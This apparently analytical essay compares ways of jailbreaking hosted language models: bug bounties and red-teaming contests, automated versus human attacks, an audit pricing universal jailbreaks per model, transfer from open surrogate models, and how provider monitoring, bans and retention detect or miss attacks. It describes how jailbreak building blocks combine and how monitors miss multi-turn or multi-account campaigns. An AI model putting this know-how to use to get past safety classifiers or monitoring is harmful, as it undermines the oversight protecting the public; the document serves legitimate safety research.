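A provider might notice such a project from the volume of requests, but neither main study tested this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Providers can evidently detect data collection on that scale, at least afterwards. Kaunismaa and colleagues needed only a few thousand exchanges, less than a thousandth as many. Their results also suggest that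 ordinary training on a hosted model's answers could unintentionally improve an open model's performance on harmful tasks.

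## Bug bounties and contests: what skilled people achieve by hand

Companies also test their safeguards by paying people to break them. A bug bounty pays for each finding that meets its rules, and a contest pays whoever does best. The participants attack the target directly, mostly by hand, so their results suggest what an attacker can do without an open model.

### How much a failed search proves

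One working jailbreak proves that a system can be broken, but a bounty that finds none is harder to interpret. If participants find jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in *T* hours is

*P*(none) = e^(−λ*T*)

This chance falls to 5% when λ = 3/*T*. So 3,000 hours without a jailbreak are still compatible with a true rate of one per 1,000 hours, and 1,000 hours without one are compatible with a rate of one per 333 hours. The formula also treats all hours as equally productive, but a few people find most of the jailbreaks.

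The rules affect the results too. If only a universal jailbreak wins the prize, participants have little reason to report one that works on half the questions. Someone with a valuable jailbreak may also keep it or take it elsewhere. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks. Other rules make attacks easier than in real life, because organizers want people to keep trying and so tolerate failed attempts that might get an ordinary customer banned.

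### The Constitutional Classifiers challenge

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two tests that people often confuse. The first offered a bounty of up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by prototype classifiers, to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. However, the classifiers also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

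Anthropic then ran a public challenge from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 combined hours. All 339 passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out people who passed none. Four participants passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A second winner's jailbreak was nearly universal, but it needed changes for some questions and needed parts of the answer to the last one. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 per hour of all participants' time.

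Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. If participants worked at an even pace, they had put in about 2,600 hours by then. Had the challenge ended at that point, its organizers would have reported no universal jailbreak.

Participants faced easier conditions than a real attacker would. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses those people found.

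Willison objected that the original bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, even though partial ones would also expose worrying gaps. The public challenge supports his objection. Two of the four winners got detailed answers to all eight questions without a universal jailbreak, and an attacker who wanted those answers would not care if it took several jailbreaks to get them.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a later version of the system. No attack got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. By the formula above, the true rate could still be one success per 570 hours, which is higher than the rate in the public challenge, so the hours alone do not prove that the newer system is stronger.

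### The bounty before Claude Fable 5

Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran an external bounty on its safeguards against cyberattacks. Participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the public challenge of 2025 probably also passed 1,000 hours without one. AISI also made progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief testing window, so a short effort by specialists can be more informative than many hours from a mixed crowd.

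0DIN, another bounty program, says in *One jailbreak made headlines* that it already held 11 jailbreaks for the model when a researcher publicized one soon after the launch. Both companies' claims could be true if none of the 11 was universal. Anthropic later opened a program that accepts any potential cyber jailbreak of Fable 5. Its draft severity scale treats universality as one of four factors, which partly addresses Willison's objection.

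### Gray Swan's arena

Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for leading AI developers, runs the largest series of public contests. Its online chat community has more than 15,000 members, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. News reports often give this figure as the number of participants in its arena, but individual contests are much smaller. According to Gray Swan, the first, in September and October 2024, had 631 participants, who made about 100,000 attempts to break 25 models.

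In that contest, people often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, though usually no more than about a day. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that models have since become much more robust. The best performer on the original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Contests have since moved from chatbots to AI agents, which take more technical skill to attack, so fewer people are able and willing to do it.

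*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The attacks were prompt injections, not jailbreaks, and were placed in emails, web pages or code. To succeed, an attack had to make an AI agent do something harmful without telling its user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

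A few people had a disproportionate effect on the results. One participant wrote 63 successful variants of a single template. Together, the variants worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues also took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on every model. This is the contest's most useful evidence about open models.

| Model on which the attack first worked | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
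|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44–81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open) | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found something similar in an earlier arena contest, where attacks developed on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred best. The pattern may look stronger than it is, because participants could try a tactic on one model and adapt it to another. Some of the 44 attacks taken from Opus may therefore have begun as attacks on weaker models.

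If jailbreaks behave like these attacks, an attacker would want a surrogate about as hard to break as the target, so an easily broken open model would be a poor choice. Open models are generally easier to break than closed ones. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the difference at about 15 times in AISI's tests.

### People and programs against the same defenses

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between routes. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defenses add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model, some screen its inputs, and two rely on a test hidden from the attacker.

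The researchers used four kinds of attack:

- The gradient attack was GCG.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a model proposed a prompt, saw the reply and a score, and tried again. It had five rounds in each of 32 sessions per request, and training updated its weights across sessions.
- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario.
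- The human attack was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, so no defense faced all four. The table leaves out Data Sentinel, for which they used a different measure of success.

| Defense | Gradient | Reinforcement learning | Search | Successful human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
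| RPO | 96% | 98% | – | – |
| Circuit Breakers | – | 100% | – | – |
| StruQ | – | 100% | – | – |
| Spotlighting | – | – | Over 95% | 265 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | – | – | Over 95% | 178 |
| Meta-SecAlign | – | – | 96% | Not counted separately |
| Four input detectors | – | – | 71% to over 90% | Hundreds |
| MELON | – | – | 76%, or 95% knowing the defense | 69 |

Nasr and colleagues compared a gradient attack with another method only on RPO, an optimized safety prompt, where the two did about equally well. They apparently ran the gradient attack, GCG, directly on the defended model, so the 96% result isn't evidence that a prompt built on an open surrogate would transfer. They consider current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend the other three methods.

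The search's success rate also depends on which model the defense protects. Against Spotlighting, which marks trusted text so the model pays more attention to it, the search succeeded in 99% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 47% on GPT-5 Mini.

People and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios, each combining a model, a task and usually a defense. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had one run.

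Comparing the program with individuals is fairer. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. So in late 2025, a very good human attacker was about as successful as an automated search that used a commercial model, and a crowd was more successful than either. Nasr and colleagues expect that the program would have done considerably better with several independent runs.

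The contest's scoring rules make its other percentages hard to use. Shorter prompts earned more points, so participants who had already won a scenario had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions. In one scenario, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defense, and 23.8% succeeded with a detector called PromptGuard in front of it. The difference probably arose because different people took part or because successful participants resubmitted more often. The detector is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack.

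A bigger limitation for the question of jailbreaking is that all the human results concern prompt injection. The study tested the two jailbreak defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, only against programs, so it can't establish whether people or programs are better at jailbreaking.

Its automated attacks did not depend on open models either. The search attack used prompts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a hosted model, and the reinforcement-learning attacker started from a closed model with no safety training. Outsiders can't usually get a model like that, so they would probably need an open one for the reinforcement-learning attack.

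### Where people still have an advantage

Automated attacks have since improved relative to manual ones. Gray Swan sells an automated attacker called Shade. In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a June 2026 interview, co-founder Zico Kolter said that Shade had done quite a bit better than people in a recent competition. Fredrikson qualified this, saying that Shade finds more successful attacks in a fixed time on a specific set of tasks but is not yet superhuman. Both men have a commercial interest in Shade, though the company also profits from its human contests.

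People's clearest remaining advantage is in inventing attacks. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among those their search program tried. Kolter said that building a good automated attacker takes a lot of data from skilled people. Even Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automated the attack on the classifiers, used a jailbreak that people had found to overcome the models' own refusals. Human guidance also helps in combining known techniques, since expert-guided attacks found more universal jailbreaks in an audit discussed in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

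Once someone has invented an attack, a program can repeat and vary it with far less effort than a person can. Skilled people are therefore most useful against new defenses, or when each failed attempt sets the attacker back.

### Do contestants need open models?

One claim from Gray Swan suggests that open models matter a great deal. According to its description, CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* includes Fredrikson's account of jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The description names no study.

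He was probably referring to the experiment in the 2023 GCG paper, which he co-wrote with Kolter. It fits his description because its surrogates were small open models. Kolter gives the same account in a talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. If this is the right study, "straight" is fair for GPT-3.5 but not for Claude 2, which the suffixes almost never broke.

The claim also describes later frontier models poorly, because attacks built on small open models have added little or nothing against them. The conversations that did transfer well to GPT-5 came from practice on gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model.

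Contestants may practice on open models at home, but contest records would not include this because they cover only what participants send to the contest's servers. Contestants have less reason to practice privately than real attackers do, because they can try the actual target as often as they like without losing their accounts.

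## Audits that put a price on breaking each hosted model

In a contest, a model's result depends partly on who attacks it, whereas an audit sends every model the same attacks and can also record what they cost. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the most detailed audit of this kind in June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would pay in API charges to find a universal jailbreak for each of four hosted models. FAR.AI tested the open models Kimi and DeepSeek separately. None of the attacks was built on a surrogate, so the estimates apply to an attacker working without one.

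### How the audit works

The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. Twenty-three are core strategies that carry the harmful request, for example inside a document for the model to complete. Another 21 add context, such as a persona, 17 transform the text, such as by encoding it, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The researchers usually rewrote what they found, because providers patch widely shared prompts. The ideas are public, but an attacker would still have to turn them into working prompts.

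The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways, and the audit tested 1,500 of them. A program picked 1,000 at random. One experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose the other 500 by hand, without tailoring them to any model.

Each combination had to work on requests from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. There were 72 requests per domain. Half were technical questions that would be dangerous whatever the stated reason, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. As a control, which many transfer studies lack, the researchers also sent each of the 360 requests ten times with no attack. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

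To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain.

Open models did help with the preparation. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote many of the requests, and three other open models checked the technical ones because closed models often refused to rate them. An attacker needs far fewer requests than an audit does and could write them by hand, so open models would save an attacker only a little time.

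### Two models broke and two held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

Expertise helped more than the counts suggest, because the expert pool was half the size. The share of combinations that worked rose from 6.3% in the random search to 77% in the expert pool on Grok, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. An attacker with this red-teamer's knowledge would need one or two tries on Grok and two or three on Gemini. The red-teamer mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but used the few blocks that work well and left out those that do nothing or backfire.

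Finding no universal jailbreaks in a random sample of 1,000 combinations does not rule them out. If 0.3% of the 100 million combinations, or 300,000, were universal jailbreaks, a sample of that size would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The 500 expert failures are more reassuring, since the same combinations usually broke Grok. The researchers ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at only medium reasoning effort in the first stage, but this does not explain why they did better, since more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

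No combination was universal in biology on any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch statement, says that an attack on Grok costing $58 worked in every domain tested, which contradicts the full report. Biology also took the most effort in AISI's tests. According to Davies, an expert needed 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

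Filters probably explain much of this. With no attack, all four providers blocked at least 80% of the biology requests before the model produced anything. Google blocked none of the requests about cyberattacks, explosives or radiological and nuclear weapons, and Gemini had universal jailbreaks in all three domains. But other defenses can also work. OpenAI blocked at most 20% of chemical, nuclear and explosives requests at this stage, and GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted the attacks.

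### From API bills to a price

The $58 and $278 figures are averages, the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Timm and colleagues give a second estimate in an appendix because a real attacker could stop at the first jailbreak, and because the average counts near-copies as separate jailbreaks.

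It imagines an attacker who works through the combinations in random order. The attacker tries each on 8 requests and drops it if fewer than 4 succeed. The survivors get a longer test of 103 attempts, and the attacker stops at the first that succeeds at least 75% of the time. The expected cost is

cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*V* / *W*) × *R*

where *c* is the average price of one attempt and *s* is the share of combinations that pass the short test. *V* is the number of combinations tested, *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, and *R* is a correction for near-duplicates.

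The bracket gives the average number of attempts per combination, since a combination that fails takes 8 attempts and one that survives takes 103. The researchers chose 103 because that is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%.

*V* / *W* is the number of combinations the attacker expects to try. To get *W*, the researchers add up each combination's chance of passing both tests. They first adjust its observed success rate, counting anything up to 50% as complete failure and anything above 90% as complete success. This makes the cutoff sharp, so a combination with an observed rate of 80% has about a 97% chance of passing the long test, while one at 70% has less than 2%.

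*R* depends on how many building blocks the successful combinations share. If *n* equally good jailbreaks all overlap to the same degree *ρ*, it simplifies to

*R* = 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*

*ρ* is the number of blocks two combinations share divided by the number that appear in either. For ten jailbreaks, *R* is 1 if they have no blocks in common, 2.8 if *ρ* is 0.2, and 10 if they are identical.

In an invented example, each attempt costs 2 cents, one combination in ten passes the short test, and 10 in 1,000 pass both tests. The attacker averages 17.5 attempts per combination, which costs 35 cents, and expects to try 100 combinations, for a total of $35. With an overlap of one fifth, the correction raises the total to $98.

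That last step is debatable. If 10 of 1,000 combinations work, a random search takes about 100 tries to find one, whether or not the ten are similar. Similarity matters more after the provider patches the first jailbreak, because the patch may also stop the others if they are similar. The figures below are therefore probably somewhat high as estimates of what the first jailbreak costs.

| Model and method | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
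|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with short test | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, long test only | $719 | >$14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with short test | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long test only | $3,300 | >$14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, either method | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

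Grok was always the cheapest model to break, followed by Gemini, even when the researchers varied the length of the short test, the 75% threshold and other settings. The order of the domains is less robust. By the plain average, cyber was Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but by the second estimate it was the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. Perhaps the cyber jailbreaks were unusually alike, or only just cleared the threshold.

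### The $14,200 bound

When no combination works, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The researchers then set *W* to 3, for the same reason that a bounty with no finds in *T* hours is compatible with a rate of 3/*T*. This gives a lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak, if one exists. The bound depends as much on the size of the test as on the model, because doubling the number of failed combinations would double it.

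The published bound of $14,200 also looks too high for an attacker who uses the short test. That test cut the estimated price by a factor of roughly 5 to 11 on Grok and Gemini. It should save even more on a model that resists nearly every combination, since most failures would take 8 attempts instead of 103. Yet the published bound is the same with or without the test. Scaling it by 8/103 would give about $1,100.

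FAR.AI bases its claim that the cost of breaking these models varies more than a hundredfold on a comparison of the $14,200 bound with the plain average of $58. With $1,100 as the bound and the second estimate's figures for Grok and Gemini, the gap would be at least 2- to 11-fold, depending on the model and domain. The true gap could be far larger, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have no universal jailbreak of this kind. The evidence that these two models are stronger is sound, but it comes more from the counts of jailbreaks than from the prices.

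### What the judge missed

Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to score each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details. An answer counted as a success only if it passed on all three. They compared the results with their own labels on 600 responses. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 24.7% of those on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

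Missing a quarter of successes matters a great deal because a jailbreak must score 75% to count. If the misses fell at random, a jailbreak that always worked on Gemini would score about 75% and barely count. Since 231 expert combinations did count, the misses must fall mostly on weaker jailbreaks and borderline answers. The audit still probably undercounts jailbreaks on Grok and Gemini and makes those models look more expensive to break than they are.

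In biology, the judge missed a third of successes. At that rate, a perfect jailbreak would score 67% and usually fail to count as universal, so the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology may be partly due to the judge's errors. The rate is uncertain because it is based on 60 successes. Ten biology jailbreaks also did pass under this judge on the older Grok 4.3.

The error rates may also be slightly too low. After the first comparison, the researchers rechecked the 84 responses on which the judge and the human labels disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 labels. This lowered the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. They did not recheck the responses on which both agreed, so the review could only increase agreement between the judge and the labels.

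Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. This is less of a concern now that Zhu and colleagues have found that jailbroken Claude models keep nearly all of their ability.

### Attacks the audit left out

The audit excluded every attack that adapts its prompts to the target model, including GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running a separate search for each of so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. The researchers acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed prompts stop making progress.

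*Proprietary problems*, a test of 15 closed models by the security vendor Cisco, suggests how much a fixed test can miss. On Claude Opus 4.5, single messages succeeded 2.19% of the time and attacks over several turns succeeded 11.16% of the time. On GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. Three Amazon models, however, resisted the longer attacks better than single messages.

The queries for an adaptive attack can also cost far less than $14,200. AISI's search against an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers cost $330. The bound for Claude Fable 5 therefore applies to one kind of search, and a cheaper route may exist. Because the audit did not include GCG, it provides no direct evidence on whether a surrogate would help against the two models that withstood its attacks.

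### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI turned its set of attacks into a benchmark for developers, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found jailbreak of these kinds reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already stop with publicly described defenses, such as input and output filters and monitoring of the model's reasoning or internal activity. Even a model that passes is not necessarily secure.

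The argument is persuasive because two developers meet the standard, but the standard sets no limit on refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would pass. Anthropic blocked all 360 of the audit's requests before Claude Fable 5 could answer, and the audit does not show how many honest customers Anthropic would also have blocked. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring models on both harmful requests and harmless ones of the same type.

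### Models released since July

FAR.AI's report gives prices only for models available in mid-July 2026, and such figures go out of date quickly. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Other organizations have tested newer models, but they publish success rates or scores instead of prices.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from the company's contests and reports the chance that a single attempt works.

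| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one break after about 24 attempts at biological misuse on GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. These are breaks on individual requests, which are easier to achieve than universal jailbreaks, so a model could pass FAR.AI's audit and still answer a single harmful request within a few dozen attempts. On all three models, the safeguards for biology were slightly easier to break than those for chemistry, the reverse of FAR.AI's finding.

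Grok may have improved too. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5 Labs, another security vendor, rank Grok 4.7 High third for resistance to common attacks, behind two Claude models, with a score of 93.31. It is hard to tell how much of July's weakness remains without a rerun of FAR.AI's combinations on Grok 4.7.

### What a surrogate could save

Open models can save an attacker at most what the cheapest attack without them would cost. For the models that broke, the audit puts an upper limit on that saving. Someone with FAR.AI's toolkit could expect to spend $58 by the plain average, or up to $206 by the second estimate, to get a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 outside biology. Even a free surrogate whose attacks always transferred could save no more than that in API charges.

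Getting caught adds little to the cost here. The first stage of the random search sent each model 40,000 requests, or about 630 for every universal jailbreak found on Grok and 2,200 for every one found on Gemini. If every request raised a flag, replacement accounts would add about $32 per jailbreak on Grok and $111 on Gemini, at the hypothetical rate used earlier of $5 per 100 flags. An expert who needed only two or three combinations would raise far fewer flags. Where public techniques work this well, an attacker has little reason to build a surrogate attack.

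The main cost missing from these figures is that of building the toolkit. FAR.AI said in its launch statement that a simple search turns up some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes, but it took skilled people to adapt them and automate the testing. A beginner could learn which blocks work by trying them on an open model, without risking an account. Nobody has measured how much that would save, and what works on the open model might not work on the hosted one.

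The limit also does not apply in biology, or to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the audit found no workable attack in those cases and so no price for a surrogate to undercut. Many attackers can avoid those two models by choosing a weaker one, so open models could matter most to the few who need the abilities of the best-defended systems. If Google and xAI match those safeguards, more attackers will need to break a well-defended model, and practicing privately on an open model could become more valuable.

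## Provider records: how visible each route is

Attackers who practice on an open model hide their failed attempts from the hosted model's provider. How much that helps them depends on how many attempts other routes would leave in the provider's records and whether the provider would notice them.

### What reaches the provider

When an attacker practices on a surrogate, the provider sees only the finished attack. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues practiced their conversations on gpt-oss-120b, then sent each one to the hosted models as a single query, with the assistant's earlier turns already filled in. A provider that keeps its outputs could in principle notice that its model never wrote those turns, but honest developers also edit conversations or carry them over from other models.

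A query-only search runs on the provider's servers, where failed attempts can raise flags. Anthropic describes a system in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a more accurate one. The provider can therefore tell which exchanges looked suspicious even when it let them through, while the attacker learns only whether the system blocked an attempt.

Human attackers, and attacker models that hold a conversation, leave a record that an investigator can read, typically a request, a refusal and a series of rewordings. But automated monitoring can still miss these attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that scores the harmfulness of each turn and raises an alarm when the running total gets too high. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor missed 87.89% of those. It raised an alarm in 15.1% of the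 other conversations, so an alarm was slightly less likely when the jailbreak worked. Most turns in these attacks were polite and became harmful only in combination.

### Queries to the target per success

One way to compare the routes' visibility is

queries to the target per success = queries sent to the hosted model / number of successes

Seven of the 40 conversations practiced on gpt-oss-120b (17.5%) worked on Claude Opus 4.7. This figure doesn't count attempts on the surrogate, gpt-oss-120b.

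*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests attacks built on the same surrogate, Qwen3-8B, against OpenAI's o4-mini. GCG's prompts worked 2.0% of the time, and those from the paper's own method, AGR, 64.0%. The researchers sent only prompts that had already worked on the surrogate.

For manual attacks, Anthropic counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. People found 13 in 695,000 queries to an older version of its classifiers and 5 in 569,000 queries to a newer one. The public bounty on Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task, according to SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*.

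| Attack | Target | Queries per success | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations practiced on gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5 | 1.4 | One harmful answer |
| Conversations practiced on gpt-oss-120b | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.7 | One harmful answer |
| AGR prompts built on Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 1.6 | One harmful answer |
| GCG prompts built on Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 50 | One harmful answer |
| Manual attacks | Claude Fable 5 | 50,000 | A jailbreak for one task |
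| Manual attacks | Anthropic's older classifiers | 53,000 | A high-risk vulnerability |
| Manual attacks | Anthropic's newer classifiers | 114,000 | A high-risk vulnerability |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | A universal jailbreak |

The figures of 5.7 and 660,000 in this table concern different defenses, so they don't show that a surrogate makes an attack 100,000 times less visible. Only 10 of the 50 requests in the gpt-oss-120b study were about chemical or biological harm, and the rest covered subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. For most of the 50, the main obstacle was probably Claude's own refusal training. Davies and colleagues used their 660,000 queries against a classifier for biological misuse, not the model's refusals.

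A transferred conversation yields one answer, while a universal jailbreak can be reused until the provider fixes the weakness. If an attacker used the jailbreak for 1,000 answers, the search for it would add 660 queries to each. The "one in six" figure is an average over different requests. Opus 4.7 completely refused 26 of the 40 conversations, so someone who wants one particular answer can't count on getting it within six tries.

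### What bans and identity checks add to the cost

Account enforcement turns visibility into a cost:

enforcement cost per success = *Q* × *f* × *a* / *b*

Here *Q* is the number of queries per success, and *f* is the share of those queries that are flagged. The provider closes an account after *b* flags, and a new one costs the attacker *a*. Identity checks raise *a*, and stricter enforcement lowers *b*.

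The invented figures used earlier assume that half of the queries raise a flag and that a $5 account lasts for 100 flags. At those rates, Boundary Point Jailbreaking costs $16,500 in accounts, and a successful conversation on Opus 4.7 costs 24 cents, even if every failed one raises a flag. If the provider instead closes accounts after 10 flags and identity checks raise the price of a replacement to $50, both costs rise a hundredfold, to $1.65 million and $24. Stricter enforcement can therefore make a long search unaffordable, but it barely affects someone who arrives with a finished prompt.

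A provider can be stricter about flags if honest customers rarely trigger them. Anthropic's newest classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the first version. At that rate, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests would trigger 0.5 flags on average, and if false flags fell at random, only about one such customer in 6,000 would trigger five or more. An attacker whose search triggered flags on half its queries would have 500 after 1,000 requests.

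False flags fall more often on people who do security work, though. SC Media reported that after Claude Fable 5 launched, a security researcher at IBM complained that it rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post. A security company could therefore trigger more flags in a day than an attacker with a finished prompt ever does. A ban threshold low enough to catch the attacker would also ban the company, unless the provider had verified the company's identity.

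### How well batch-level monitoring works

Batch-level monitoring looks for patterns across many queries instead of judging each one separately. The idea came from image recognition, where an attacker has to send many similar pictures to find one that fools a classifier. Some of the defenses described in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) look for that similarity, but they can also flag harmless series, such as stills from a security camera. Another looks for accounts that send many inputs near the classifier's decision boundary. This seems suited to Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which seeks out borderline inputs, but an attacker who can produce many of them is probably already close to success.

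Tests on language models show that looking at a user's whole history helps detect attacks. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) split harmful projects into innocent-looking steps and ran each step in a separate session. A detector that judged sessions one at a time caught 44.6% of the attacks, and 96.2% of its flags were correct. Their own detector records which components of a known type of attack each user has obtained and flags users who have collected enough of them. It caught 75.0% of the attacks, and its reported scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct.

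That precision would be much lower in real traffic, because the test set was balanced between attacks and harmless cases. If half the cases were attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, with one attacker per 1,000 users, only about one flag in 50 would be correct. The true figure might be better, since the harmless cases included failed attacks, which are probably harder to recognize as harmless than ordinary chats. The detector also relies on each attacker keeping to one user ID. Isak and Dressman propose linking payment details, devices and internet addresses next.

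*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied what a provider can do without such links. The attackers were 50 accounts, hidden among real chat users, that together collected training data from a model. Monitors that checked accounts individually caught almost none of these campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

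But the attackers made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. On a large service, their share would be far smaller. Honest customers can also look like attackers. When Khilar simulated a customer testing a model on a standard set of math problems from 3 or 10 accounts, the alarm went off in about 80% of weeks.

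Monitoring works much better when combined with identity links. Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of a campaign's accounts when given 30% of them, although this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

None of these tests involved a jailbreak search against a hosted model. Such a search might be easier to detect than data collection because it produces so many flags.

### Retention, and who sees the alarm

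A provider can compare queries over time only if they are stored. Many business customers had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and replies after processing them. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for Claude Fable 5 and its other most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives Best-of-N as an example of an attack that is visible only across many requests.

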